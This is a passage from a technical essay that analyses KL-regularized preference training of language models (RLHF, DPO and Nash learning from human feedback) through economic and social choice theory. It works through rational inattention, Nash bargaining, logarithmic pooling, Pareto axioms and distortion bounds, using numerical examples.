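Economists who study imperfect choice have a more flexible idea. Mattsson and Weibull (2002), in *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality*, model a person who has to make an effort to bring about any desired outcome, and they subtract the disutility of that effort from the person's utility. Their earlier working paper, *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (2000), describes it as effort spent on avoiding mistakes. One form of the disutility yields the multinomial logit, a standard model of choice among several options:

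P(y) = e^(r(y)/β) / Σ_z e^(r(z)/β).

This is the optimal policy for a uniform reference model, without the starting weights that an uneven one adds.

Such weights appear explicitly in the work of Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*. Their decision maker does not know what each action will pay and can buy information before choosing. The price is λ times the expected reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions the person needs to ask. If the payoffs turn out to be v_1, …, v_N, the person chooses action i with probability

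P_i(v) = P⁰_i · e^(v_i/λ) / Σ_j P⁰_j · e^(v_j/λ),

where P⁰_i is the probability of choosing i before learning anything about the payoffs. Writing r for v, β for λ and π_ref for P⁰ turns this into the formula for π*.

Matějka and McKay also show that, if at least three actions have a positive chance of being chosen, two conditions are necessary and sufficient for behaviour to follow the formula. First, the odds between two actions may depend only on which actions they are and what consequences they have, not on the consequences of other actions. Second, when two actions have the same consequence, the odds between them must not depend on what that consequence is. For a language model, the second condition means that the odds between two equally good responses are the same however good both of them are. In π*, these odds are the same as under the reference model.

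The two frameworks differ in where their weights come from. In rational inattention, the decision maker also chooses P⁰ to maximize the expected value of λ · log Σ_j P⁰_j · e^(v_j/λ), so an action that is worse than some other action in every possible state gets zero weight. The corresponding quantity in preference training is β log Z, the value of the objective at its optimum. If the developers of the three-response model chose its reference probabilities this way, they would put all the probability on A and raise the objective from 0.855 to 2. B could not then remain more probable than a response that everyone prefers to it. It can under KL-regularized training because π_ref is fixed before training begins and does not adapt to the rewards. The argument that makes P⁰ rational for an inattentive person therefore does not support any particular π_ref.

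*Inattention to States and Characteristics* (2025) combines the two cases in one model. Besides the cost of information, the decision maker incurs a KL penalty when average behaviour departs from an outside default φ. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to φ^α · P^(1−α) · e^(u/λ), where u is the option's utility, P is its average probability of being chosen, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 gives Matějka and McKay's formula. Setting α = 1 removes the self-chosen weights P, leaving φ as the only default, and gives the form of π*.

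An outside default can be an advantage when some responses are near-copies of others. With a uniform default and β = 1, A's probability in the example would be about 67%. Adding a paraphrase of B as a fourth response would cut it to about 53%, even though the paraphrase adds nothing of substance. Matějka and McKay's decision maker ignores known duplicates. A language model's reference distribution has a similar effect if it splits B's 60% between the two wordings, because A's probability then stays at 15.7%. This holds only if the rewards stay the same, and Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates in the comparison data can change the fitted rewards.

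For KL-regularized training, "costly to leave" is close to a literal description. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the objective as penalizing the policy for leaving the neighbourhood of the reference policy. A policy that always gave response y would incur a penalty of β · log(1/π_ref(y)), which is larger for responses that are rarer under π_ref. In the example, the penalty is about 0.5β for B and 3β for A. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) replaces the penalty with a constraint that the policy's divergence from π_ref be at most τ. In the example, a limit of about τ = 0.154 would lead to the same policy as β = 1.

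It is also hard to tell afterwards how much a default of this kind influenced a choice. *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness* (Ke, 2018) gives axioms under which an observer can recover from a person's choices both a utility function and a separate "propensity function", which describes how likely each alternative is to be chosen. An observer cannot make that separation from a single trained policy, because doubling a response's reference weight has the same effect on π* as adding β log 2 to its reward. Someone who sees only the trained model cannot tell whether a response is common because annotators liked it or because the reference model already produced it often.

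### A disagreement point that protects each party

In a negotiation, the status quo is what each side gets if the talks fail. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) uses the model that Nash introduced in 1950, which consists of a set of feasible outcomes and a disagreement point. If u_i is party i's utility from an outcome and d_i its utility without agreement, Nash's solution maximizes the product of the gains,

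(u_1 − d_1) · (u_2 − d_2) · … · (u_n − d_n),

over the outcomes that make every party better off. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) lists the axioms that characterize it: symmetry, scale invariance, Pareto efficiency and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The disagreement point protects each party separately, since nobody has to accept an agreement worth less than d_i.

KL-regularized training gives a guarantee that looks similar. The optimal policy scores at least as well on the objective as the reference model, which pays no penalty, so

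E_π*[r(y)] − β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≥ E_ref[r(y)].

Since the divergence is never negative, average reward under π* is at least as high as under π_ref. The exact gain follows from the expression for the reward on which DPO rests. Averaging it over π*, then over π_ref, and subtracting yields

E_π*[r(y)] − E_ref[r(y)] = β · [KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*)].

In the three-response example both divergences are about 0.154, so the average reward rises by about 0.31.

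This guarantee applies only to average utility, so some users can end up worse off than under the reference model. Suppose that 70% of users want one response and 30% want the opposite one. Each user has a utility of 1 for the response they want and 0 for the other. The reference model produces each response half the time, so everyone starts with an expected utility of 0.5. If the reward is average utility, the two responses have rewards of 0.7 and 0.3. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the majority's response by e^(0.4/0.2) = e² ≈ 7.4. The probability of the minority's response falls to about 0.12, and so does the minority's expected utility.

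| | Reference model | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's expected utility | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Minority's expected utility | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Average utility | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Bargaining from the reference model would change nothing. The two groups' expected utilities always add up to one, so any policy that gives one group more than 0.5 gives the other less, and the reference model is the only policy both would accept. Giving the majority more weight in the bargaining would not help it, because there is no gain to divide.

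The minority would lose more if the developers fitted Bradley–Terry rewards to the two groups' labels. The reward gap would then be ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 instead of 0.4, and the minority's response would fall to about 1.4%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this effect preference collapse, and shows that KL-based RLHF can in certain cases turn a preference imbalance into a 0% to 100% split. With fitted rewards, the average-reward guarantee also no longer extends to average utility. If the majority cared only slightly and the minority cared a great deal, noiseless labels would still split 70% to 30%, and training would raise the fitted reward while making users worse off on average.

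As the penalty weakens, a group's expected utility changes with 1/β at a rate equal to the covariance between the group's utility and the reward under the current policy. A group therefore loses when it tends to dislike the responses that have high rewards. In the 70/30 case, the covariance is negative for the minority from the start. Average reward cannot fall, because the covariance of the reward with itself is a variance, which is never negative.

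The difference from bargaining is larger when a compromise exists. Suppose a third response gives everyone a utility of 0.6, and the reference model produces it 10% of the time and each of the others 45% of the time. Both groups now start with an expected utility of 0.51. Nash's solution is to give the compromise every time, which raises both groups to 0.6. KL-regularized training with average utility as the reward and β = 0.2 raises the compromise's probability only from 10% to 10.6%. The probability of the majority's response rises to 79%, and the minority's expected utility falls to 0.17.

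Developers who want protection for each group have to add it. *Projection Optimization* (2025) considers requiring the lowest expected reward on any objective, minus the KL divergence, to stay above a threshold. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm that adds bargaining to a training run and leaves any existing KL penalty unchanged. At each step, it computes a separate gradient for every objective, solves a Nash bargaining problem to weight them, and updates the model with the weighted sum.

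A single point can serve as both a disagreement point and an anchor. In *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD*, a competitive phase ends at an equilibrium that sets the disagreement levels and then serves as the optimizer's fixed anchor. When there are several solutions, the optimizer reaches the one closest to the anchor. The disagreement levels determine what counts as an improvement for each party. The reference model in KL-regularized training resembles the anchor. It could also serve as a disagreement point, since it is often the model users would get if preference training did not go ahead, but the objective would need to include each group's utility under it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) observes that designers of multi-agent systems must specify this fallback for each agent but usually leave it implicit.

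### An extra voter

The status quo can also enter a collective decision as one more participant with preferences of its own. Splitting the KL divergence into two parts puts the reference model in this position. Since −β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals β · Σ π(y) log π_ref(y) − β · Σ π(y) log π(y), the training objective is

J(π) = E_π[r(y) + β · log π_ref(y)] + β · H(π),

where H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y) is the entropy of the policy, which is greatest when all responses are equally likely. The reference model has disappeared from the penalty and become part of the reward. It is as if an imaginary voter with utility β log π_ref(y) had joined the annotators, and training then maximized the combined utility with a general preference for variety.

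Absolute Pareto holds for the enlarged profile. Let s(y) = r(y) + β log π_ref(y) be the combined utility, so that π*(y) is proportional to e^(s(y)/β). Suppose every annotator prefers a to b and the extra voter does not prefer b, so π_ref(a) ≥ π_ref(b). If the reward is always higher for a response that every annotator prefers, then r(a) > r(b), so s(a) > s(b) and π*(a) > π*(b).

| Response | Reward | Extra voter's utility (β = 1) | Combined utility | Optimal policy |
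|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.157 |
| B | 1 | −0.51 | 0.49 | 0.694 |
| C | 0 | −1.05 | −1.05 | 0.149 |

Counting the extra voter, the three-response example has no unanimous vote to override. The annotators rank A over B over C, and the extra voter ranks B over C over A. The extra voter's preference for B over A, about 2.5 points, outweighs the annotators' one-point preference for A over B. The annotators' two-point preference for A over C just outweighs the extra voter's 1.95-point preference for C over A.

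The extra voter's utilities are fixed before anyone expresses a preference and are the same for every profile, so one can use them to predict which unanimous preferences will prevail. This makes the result stronger than the trivial one, in which any rule satisfies the Pareto principle once we add a voter who always wants what the rule selects.

But this voter has powers that no annotator has. If the reward is the average of n annotators' utilities, multiplying the objective by n shows that the extra voter contributes nβ · log π_ref(y), added to the sum of theirs. Going from ten annotators to ten thousand therefore does not dilute its influence. Its utilities also have no lower limit. A response with a reference probability of zero has a utility of minus infinity, which is effectively a veto, whereas a single annotator among many can move a Borda score only slightly. Whether a starting model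 should have such a vote at all depends on whether the default is legitimate, which cannot be determined from the formula.

### Logarithmic pooling

*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys ways to merge several probability distributions into one. One method, the logarithmic opinion pool, raises each distribution to a non-negative weight, multiplies the results and rescales the product to sum to one. The weights also sum to one. The optimal policy π* has nearly this form. Let q(y) be the distribution proportional to e^(r(y)), where r is the annotators' reward. Then π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · q(y)^(1/β). The exponents are 1 and 1/β, so unlike the pool's weights, they sum to more than one.

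Giving the reference model a weight of β/(1 + β) and q a weight of 1/(1 + β) produces a proper pool. Raising that pool to the power (1 + β)/β and rescaling gives back π*. Because this power is greater than 1, the policy ranks responses as the pool does but separates them more sharply. In the example with β = 1, the equal-weight pool gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.25, 0.52 and 0.24, while the optimal policy gives them 0.157, 0.694 and 0.149. Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, call this kind of averaging geometric pooling and distinguish it from multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the distributions without averaging. At β = 1 the optimal policy is the multiplicative pool of π_ref and q.

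An exact logarithmic pool appears if each group of annotators has its own policy. Genest, in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, studied people who hold different opinions but share a common likelihood, the factor by which Bayes' rule updates a probability when new data arrive. With logarithmic pooling, it makes no difference whether they update first and pool afterwards or the other way round. A shared reference model behaves like that common factor. Suppose group i has reward r_i and trains its own policy, proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r_i(y)/β). Pooling these policies with weights w_i gives

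π_ref(y) · exp(Σ_i w_i r_i(y) / β),

up to rescaling, because the exponents on π_ref add up to one. This is the optimal policy for the weighted average reward. The reference model enters once, however many groups take part.

In the 70/30 case, each group's own policy would produce its favourite response about 99.3% of the time. Pooling the two policies logarithmically, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, gives the minority's response a probability of 12%, the same as joint training. A linear pool, which averages the probabilities, would give it 30%. So the minority's loss here comes from combining the groups' preferences through the average reward, and the even-handed reference model does not prevent it.

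Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*, stress that the result of a logarithmic pool depends heavily on the weights, which they intend to reflect how reliable each source is. In preference training, β sets the balance between the reference model and the annotators. A β chosen to keep training stable may not reflect the reliability of either.

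The pooling literature is also mainly about beliefs. Genest and Zidek deal primarily with experts who state their uncertainty about some quantity, and Dietrich and List defend geometric and multiplicative pooling on epistemic grounds, as ways of using the information behind people's opinions. A policy's probability for a response, by contrast, is only how often the model gives that response. These epistemic arguments support the formula for π* if the reference model and the annotators are both evidence about which response is best, but they have much less force where the annotators want different things.

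## The view that axioms should be judged relative to the reference model

If developers want a model that annotators like and that also stays close to a model they already know, absolute Pareto is an unfair test, because it may hold the trained policy to a standard that only more distant policies can meet. On this view, an aggregation rule's output should be compared with policies that are as close to the reference model as it is.

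### What a limited move can achieve

The three-response example supports this view. Every annotator ranks A over B over C, the reference probabilities are 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35, and the optimal policy at β = 1 has a divergence of 0.154 from the reference model. No policy within that divergence makes A as likely as B. The lowest-divergence policy that ties them gives both the geometric mean of their reference probabilities, rescaled so that the three probabilities sum to 1. It has a divergence of 0.36, with A and B at about 0.249 each and C, the worst response, the most likely at 0.503.

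Among the policies that satisfy absolute Pareto for all three pairs, the one nearest the reference model gives each response a probability of one third. Its divergence is 0.42, almost three times that of the optimal policy, yet it gives annotators slightly less of what they want, with an average reward of 1.000 compared with 1.008.

The optimal policy satisfies a version of the Pareto principle restricted to policies that diverge no further from the reference model than it does. None of these policies has a higher average reward. If the reward is the annotators' average utility, none of them can make every annotator better off, since that would raise the average.

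This argument depends on the reward being average utility. Bradley–Terry rewards usually don't equal average utility when annotators disagree, so RLHF, which can move only a limited distance from the reference model, can move toward the wrong responses. A rival method avoids this problem by not using a reward.

### A game between two policies

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) uses a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability P(y ≻ z) that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Let P(y ≻ π) be the probability that y wins against a response drawn from the policy π, and P(π ≻ π′) the probability that a response from π wins against one from π′. Two players each choose a policy. In the regularized game that Munos, Valko and colleagues define in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, the first player receives

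P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref),

where τ is the penalty weight, and the second player receives one minus this amount. Each player pays for its own divergence and gains from the other's. Munos and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium. Without the penalty, an equilibrium policy is a maximal lottery, a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin.

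To find the regularized equilibrium, hold the opponent's policy π′ fixed. The last term is then constant, and the first player faces the RLHF objective with P(y ≻ π′) in place of the reward. The best reply is therefore proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π′)/τ). The game treats the players alike, so exchanging their policies in one equilibrium gives another. Since there is only one, both players must use the same policy, which is its own best reply:

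π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) / Z.

Here π appears on both sides, so the formula does not give the equilibrium directly. Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm, Nash-MD, that approaches it step by step. Each step forms a logarithmic pool of the current policy and the reference model, then reweights each response in the pool by its exponentiated win rate against the pool. If the policy is a table of probabilities, the equilibrium's divergence from the policy after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), so the guarantee is weaker when the penalty is small.

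Dividing π(a) by π(b) gives

π(a) / π(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp([P(a ≻ π) − P(b ≻ π)] / τ).

Suppose every annotator has a consistent ranking and puts a above b. Against any third response, a wins at least as often as b does. Against either a or b, a scores one half more than b, since a response scores one half against itself. The difference in win rates is therefore at least (π(a) + π(b))/2. This is positive whenever the reference model can produce the two responses, so the odds of a against b rise and relative Pareto holds.

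Absolute Pareto does not hold. As with IPO, the exponential factor cannot exceed e^(1/τ), so b stays more likely whenever the reference odds in its favour are larger than that, and it can stay more likely even when they are smaller. In the three-response example with error-free labels and τ = 0.5, the equilibrium gives A a probability of about 0.133, B 0.696 and C 0.171. The odds of A against B rise from 0.083 to 0.191, but B is still more than five times as likely. A overtakes B only when τ falls below about 0.19.

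The equilibrium meets the standard of equal movement in a precise sense. No opponent can push its payoff below one half, so for every other policy π′,

P(π ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 + τ · [KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)].

If π′ has moved no further from the reference model than π has, π wins at least half of the comparisons between them. A policy that has moved further may beat π more than half the time, but its win rate exceeds one half by at most τ times the extra divergence. For example, always answering A beats the equilibrium policy in about 93% of comparisons. Someone who holds the relative view can accept this because that policy's divergence is 3.00, compared with 0.11 for the equilibrium policy. The result remains the central problem for anyone who thinks only the annotators' preferences should count.

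### Which axioms the penalty helps

Ezgi Korkmaz applies social choice axioms to both rules with the penalty included. The paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, first listed as *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* and later cited as *The Axiomatic Value of Regularization in AI Alignment from Human Preferences*. Korkmaz proves that regularization improves the axiomatic properties of the game-based rule, also called the von Neumann winner. Borda still fails key axioms when regularized. Korkmaz takes this as a principled reason to prefer algorithms based on the game to the standard RLHF objective.

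Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, list four properties that Korkmaz proves for the equilibrium with a KL penalty: population consistency, approximate strategy-proofness, independence of irrelevant alternatives and a version of Pareto optimality adapted to regularization. They add that these properties can fail with other regularizers. Relative Pareto is one such version of Pareto optimality, though Korkmaz may use a different one. The equilibrium formula also helps to explain the other three properties.

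Population consistency requires that if a policy is the equilibrium for each of two groups of annotators, it remain the equilibrium when the groups vote together. In the formula, the log of each density ratio equals the response's win rate divided by τ, plus a constant. Merging the groups averages their win rates, so if the equation holds for each group, it holds for both together. Exact RLHF also satisfies population consistency if both groups compare responses drawn from the same distribution, because the first-order condition for its rewards is linear in the win rates too.

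Strategy-proofness means that no one can gain by misreporting a preference. Without a penalty, a single vote that breaks a tie between two responses can move all of the probability from one to the other, whereas a penalty makes the equilibrium change smoothly. Ma and colleagues adapt a general bound that limits the change in the equilibrium to an amount proportional to the change in the preferences divided by the strength of the regularizer. For the KL penalty, one annotator among n can shift at most 1/(2nτ) of the total probability. With 1,000 annotators and τ = 0.5, that is a tenth of a percentage point, so an annotator has little to gain from misreporting.

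Independence of irrelevant alternatives needs more care because it has several versions. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a case in which adding a response reverses the order of the existing two in the RLHF reward, even though nobody's ranking of those two changes. The same can happen with three responses, R, B and G. Suppose 60% of annotators rank B over R over G, and 40% rank R over G over B. With only R and B on offer, B has the higher Borda score. Once G is added and annotators compare all pairs equally often, R has the higher score. RLHF then raises the odds of R against B for any reference model and any β, though the penalty makes the increase smaller.

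More generally, R overtakes B in Borda score when G makes up more than 20% of the comparison distribution. In the game, the same threshold applies to the equilibrium policy π. B's win rate exceeds R's by 0.1 − 0.5 · π(G), so the odds move toward R only if π produces G more than 20% of the time. Training always reduces the probability of G, since G has the lowest win rate. If the reference model produces G at most 20% of the time, the odds therefore move toward B, as the majority wants, regardless of how often G appeared in the training data.

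In the regularized game, a third response can still affect the odds between two others. With a uniform reference model and a strong penalty, G keeps almost a third of the probability and the odds move toward R. The regularized equilibrium therefore lacks the independence found in Matějka and McKay's model, where the odds between two options don't depend on the other options. A weaker form of independence does hold, in which the winner of a regularized comparison between two policies depends only on preferences among the responses those policies can produce.

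### How much average utility each rule can lose

Axioms do not say how much a failure costs. *Distortion of AI Alignment*, by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, measures the cost in average utility. The distortion of a training method is the worst case of the ratio

(highest average utility of any policy within the KL limit) / (average utility of the trained policy),

taken over all populations of users, reference models and KL limits. A distortion of 1 is perfect. The numerator includes only policies within the limit, which puts the relative view into the definition. The results carry over from a limit to a penalty, because a policy trained with a penalty is also optimal under a limit equal to its own divergence.

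Gölz and colleagues assume that user i has a utility u_i(y) between 0 and 1 for each response y and prefers y to z with probability σ(η · (u_i(y) − u_i(z))). The parameter η, which they write as β, measures how consistently users choose. At η = 5, a user picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 more than 99% of the time. They analyze a single prompt, allow the policy to take any form, and assume infinitely many comparisons in the limit, with each response appearing in some of them.

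Even then, comparisons do not reveal average utility. Suppose η = 5 and about 2.5% of users value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while everyone else values a at 0 and the others at 0.01. The intense minority and the nearly indifferent majority cancel out, so every pair of responses splits users evenly. Yet a has an average utility of about 0.025, and the others have about 0.010. A rule that sees one comparison per user has no way to tell which response is a. By this argument, Gölz and colleagues prove that no such rule can guarantee a distortion below

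D(η) = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

when there are many responses. D(η) is about 1.08 at η = 1, 2.5 at η = 5 and 5.0 at η = 10. With several comparisons per user, a cleverer rule might do better by looking for patterns within each person's answers. The bound still applies to rules that give a response that loses every head-to-head contest no more than an even share of the probability, and both Borda and maximal lotteries are rules of this kind.

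| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between about η and about η²/4 for large η | Grows at least exponentially in η |
| NLHF | D(η), or about η/2 for large η | D(η) |
| Any rule with one comparison per user | At least D(η) | At least D(η) |

NLHF achieves the best possible guarantee in both settings, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let U(π) be the average utility of a policy, and let ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η. The logistic curve is steepest in the middle, with a slope of 1/4, and flattens toward the ends. Because utilities lie between 0 and 1, it follows that

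P(π ≻ π′) − 1/2 ≤ η · [U(π)/4 − ℓ · U(π′)].

The NLHF policy π wins at least half of its comparisons with every policy inside the limit, including the policy π′ with the highest average utility. The left side is therefore at least zero for these two policies, so U(π′)/U(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D(η).

RLHF has no such protection. Gölz and colleagues use a construction with three responses, a, b and c. In an example with η = 10, one user in 5,000 values b at 1 and the other two at 0, while everyone else values a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1. In the comparison data, c appears about 22,000 times as often as a or b. Almost everyone who compares a or b with c picks c, but b beats c slightly more often than a does, because the minority nearly always picks b. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives b a higher reward than a, although a wins 73% of direct comparisons with b and has about 500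 times its average utility.

This ordering would do no harm if the policy could move to c, the best response. But suppose the reference model splits almost all the probability equally between a and b, leaving very little for c. A KL limit of log 2 is then just enough to move all the probability to either a or b. RLHF moves it to b and loses a factor of about 500 compared with a policy that always gives a, which is equally close to the reference model. NLHF would choose a because it goes by the direct comparison between a and b, and at η = 10 it is guaranteed to lose at most a factor of about 5.

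This construction relies on comparison data whose distribution is very different from the reference model's. In the usual pipeline the two distributions are similar, because the compared responses come from the reference model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the distributions are the same. Their only lower bound for that case assumes no KL limit. It is about η for large η, twice the guarantee for NLHF. A mismatch like the one in the construction is more likely when developers reuse preference data from other models. If the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF can be unbounded even at a fixed η.

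Low distortion is also a limited guarantee, because it concerns only average utility. Halpern and colleagues point out that average utility treats a response worth 2 to everyone the same as a response worth 3 to half of the annotators and 1 to the rest. NLHF does not protect minorities either. In the earlier example, a 70% majority and a 30% minority want opposite responses, and the reference model gives each response a probability of 50%. The regularized equilibrium at τ = 0.2 cuts the probability of the minority's response to about 27%, and a weaker penalty would cut it further.

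### Whether any reference model would pass

These guarantees hold for every reference model, which is the main reason to distrust them. The proof for NLHF assumes only that the permitted policies form a closed convex set, so it would also work if the reference model mostly insulted its users. With a KL limit of zero, the reference model is the only permitted policy, and every method gets a perfect distortion of 1 without improving on it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* raises the underlying worry that a KL penalty keeps the result near a pretrained model that is "not necessarily aligned".

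The poor reference model from the discussion of status quo bias illustrates how little the relative standard detects. It produces A 1% of the time, B 12% and C 87%. The rewards are still 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1.

| | Original reference model | Poor reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy (A, B, C) | 0.157, 0.694, 0.149 | 0.058, 0.257, 0.685 |
| KL from reference | 0.154 | 0.134 |
| Average reward | 1.008 | 0.373 |
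| Highest reward available anywhere, divided by average reward | 1.98 | 5.36 |

Both policies satisfy relative Pareto, and each has the highest average reward of any policy at the same distance from its reference model. But in more than two thirds of cases, the second policy gives the response that everyone ranks last.

The best reply is that the relative standard judges the aggregation rule, and that the reference model needs a separate test. If U is average utility, the total loss splits into two factors:

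U(best anywhere) / U(trained) = [U(best anywhere) / U(best within limit)] × [U(best within limit) / U(trained)].

The first factor depends only on the reference model and the limit. Distortion is a bound on the second factor, which depends on how well the rule uses the movement the limit allows. If the rewards are treated as utilities, the second factor is 1 in both columns of the table, so the whole difference between 1.98 and 5.36 comes from the reference model. As the objection holds, a good score on one factor cannot excuse a bad score on the other. But that is no reason to blame the rule for a constraint that developers imposed, and a different rule would not have helped here.

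The relative standard can also distinguish between rules. Some restricted reward models violate relative Pareto, and RLHF can do exponentially worse than NLHF around the same reference model. But the standard is much less discriminating if one compares the trained policy only with the reference model itself. Munos and colleagues trained a set of summarization models, all starting from one SFT model and regularized toward it, and used a large language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. Every trained model beat the SFT model in at least 94% of comparisons. Yet one of them, trained specifically to beat the SFT model, lost about 85% of its comparisons with the RLHF model. Munos and colleagues warn that the experiment does not establish whether RLHF or NLHF is better, since the two relied on different learned judges. It does show that a policy can easily beat the reference model and still lose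 badly to others trained from the same starting point.

Judging axioms relative to a reference model requires a reason to accept that model as the baseline. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. The preference model may be more accurate on responses like those of the reference model, and developers may need to stay near a policy they know to be safe. The first reason applies only if the comparison data resemble what the reference model produces, so it does not apply in the case where RLHF loses a factor of 500. The second applies only if someone has checked that the reference model is safe. If neither condition holds, closeness to the reference model has no value of its own, and the annotators who all prefer A to B can fairly complain about a policy that mostly gives them B.

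## The view that annotators' preferences alone should fix the policy

That complaint would stand even if the reference model were a good one. A voting rule determines the outcome from the ballots alone, so two towns that cast identical ballots elect the same candidate, whoever held the office before. KL-regularized training breaks this principle. Suppose two populations both have the preferences of the three-response example, but developers train the first population's model from the original reference model and the second's from the poor one. At β = 1, the first population mostly gets B and the second mostly gets C, although their preferences are identical.

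*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* gives a reason to doubt that the reference probabilities carry information about which responses are good, a claim one could use to defend their influence on the policy. A response's probability is a product of token probabilities, so it shrinks roughly exponentially with length, and the reference odds between a short answer and a long one may reflect little except their lengths. The paper also argues that the reference model's bias remains even with a perfect reward model. Replacing the KL divergence with another divergence from the same family, the f-divergences, does not remove it.

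*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* compares a pretrained model to a random dictatorship in which the voters are the people who wrote the training text, weighted by how much they wrote. On this reading, the extra voter in the KL penalty represents those writers, most of whom never considered the prompt. It is hard to see why the annotators should accept the writers' preferences over their own when the annotators all agree.

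### A rule built from pairwise support

Kim and colleagues (ICLR 2026) build this view into their definition of a preference learning algorithm, which is a function from the pairwise preferences P(y ≻ z) to a policy, with no other input. They require absolute Pareto and profile monotonicity, and add two axioms of their own. The first, proportionality, requires π(y) ≥ α · w(y) for every response y, where w(y) is the share of annotators who rank y first, and α is positive and may depend on the profile. The second limits how much probability a group can gain for its favourite response by misreporting its preferences.

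Random dictatorship satisfies all four, with α = 1, but no algorithm can compute it from pairwise data. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, a third in the order 2, 1, 3, and a third in the order 3, 1, 2. In another case, two thirds rank them 1, 2, 3 and the rest 3, 2, 1. Both cases produce the same pairwise percentages, but response 2 is the favourite of a third of annotators in the first case and of none in the second.

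Kim and colleagues therefore work with an upper bound. Anyone who ranks y first prefers it to every rival, so w(y) cannot exceed y's lowest pairwise support,

u(y) = min over z ≠ y of P(y ≻ z).

Their rule sets π(y) = u(y) / Σ_z u(z). The 21-voter profile shows what this lowest-support rule does.

| Candidate | Share of first places | Lowest pairwise support | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 8/21 | 8/21 | 28% |
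| L | 7/21 | 10/21 | 34% |
| M | 6/21 | 11/21 | 38% |
| N | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Every candidate gets at least 72% of its share of first-place votes. K gets 28% even though 13 of the 21 voters rank it last, because this notion of proportionality counts only first choices.

Both older axioms have short proofs. If everyone ranks a above b, then P(b ≻ a) = 0, so u(b) = 0 and the policy never produces b. This is ex post efficiency, which is stronger than the definition requires. If an annotator moves y up in their ranking, y's support against each alternative stays the same or rises, and no alternative's support rises. So u(y) cannot fall, u cannot rise for any alternative, and y's probability cannot fall.

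The result that dominated responses get zero probability depends on the labels having no errors. With the labelling errors behind the rewards of 2, 1 and 0 in the A, B, C example, the lowest supports for A, B and C are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12, and the policy gives them probabilities of about 0.653, 0.240 and 0.107. The rule counts a mistaken label as a vote from someone with a different opinion. A still gets the highest probability, and would with any reference model.

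### The experiments and the penalty they add

Kim and colleagues first tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset, drawing 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs. They measured the win rate, which is how often the policy's choice beats a film picked uniformly at random, and the proportionality level α, which is the lowest ratio of π(y) to w(y). They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on two kinds of simulated preference. One task had ten questions about favourite colours, ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated annotators. The other used 52,000 instructions and two groups, 80% and 20% of the population, who wanted different levels of expertise or different styles. For the language models, they measured the win rate against the pretrained model.

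| Task | Method | Win rate | Proportionality level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Lowest-support rule | 0.599 | 0.487 |
| Films | RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |
| Films | NLHF | 0.771 | 0 |
| Colours | Lowest-support rule | 0.616 | 0.088 |
| Colours | DPO | 0.857 | 0.000 |
| Expertise | Lowest-support rule | 0.761 | 0.143 |
| Expertise | DPO | 0.770 | 0.132 |
| Style | Lowest-support rule | 0.840 | 0.501 |
| Style | DPO | 0.848 | 0.379 |

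A more proportional policy wins less often, as one would expect, since serving minorities sometimes means giving the majority what it doesn't want. An extra parameter that sharpens the policy toward high-support responses lets developers choose a balance between proportionality and wins. With only two responses, the exact rule is perfectly proportional, but the trained models reached only 0.14 for expertise and 0.50 for style. Kim and colleagues say that noise from GPT-4.1, which classified the outputs, blurred the comparison. None of the experiments tests Pareto or monotonicity directly.

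The language-model version also reintroduces the reference model. Kim and colleagues add a KL penalty toward the pretrained model in both training phases, the one that estimates u and the one that fits the policy. The penalty coefficient was 0.1 for the colour task and 0.01 for the other. Their proofs cover only the exact rule.

The consequences of the second penalty are easy to work out. If π̂ is the policy that the rule recommends and c is the coefficient, the policy that minimizes KL(π ‖ π̂) + c · KL(π ‖ π_ref) is proportional to

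π̂(y)^(1/(1+c)) · π_ref(y)^(c/(1+c)).

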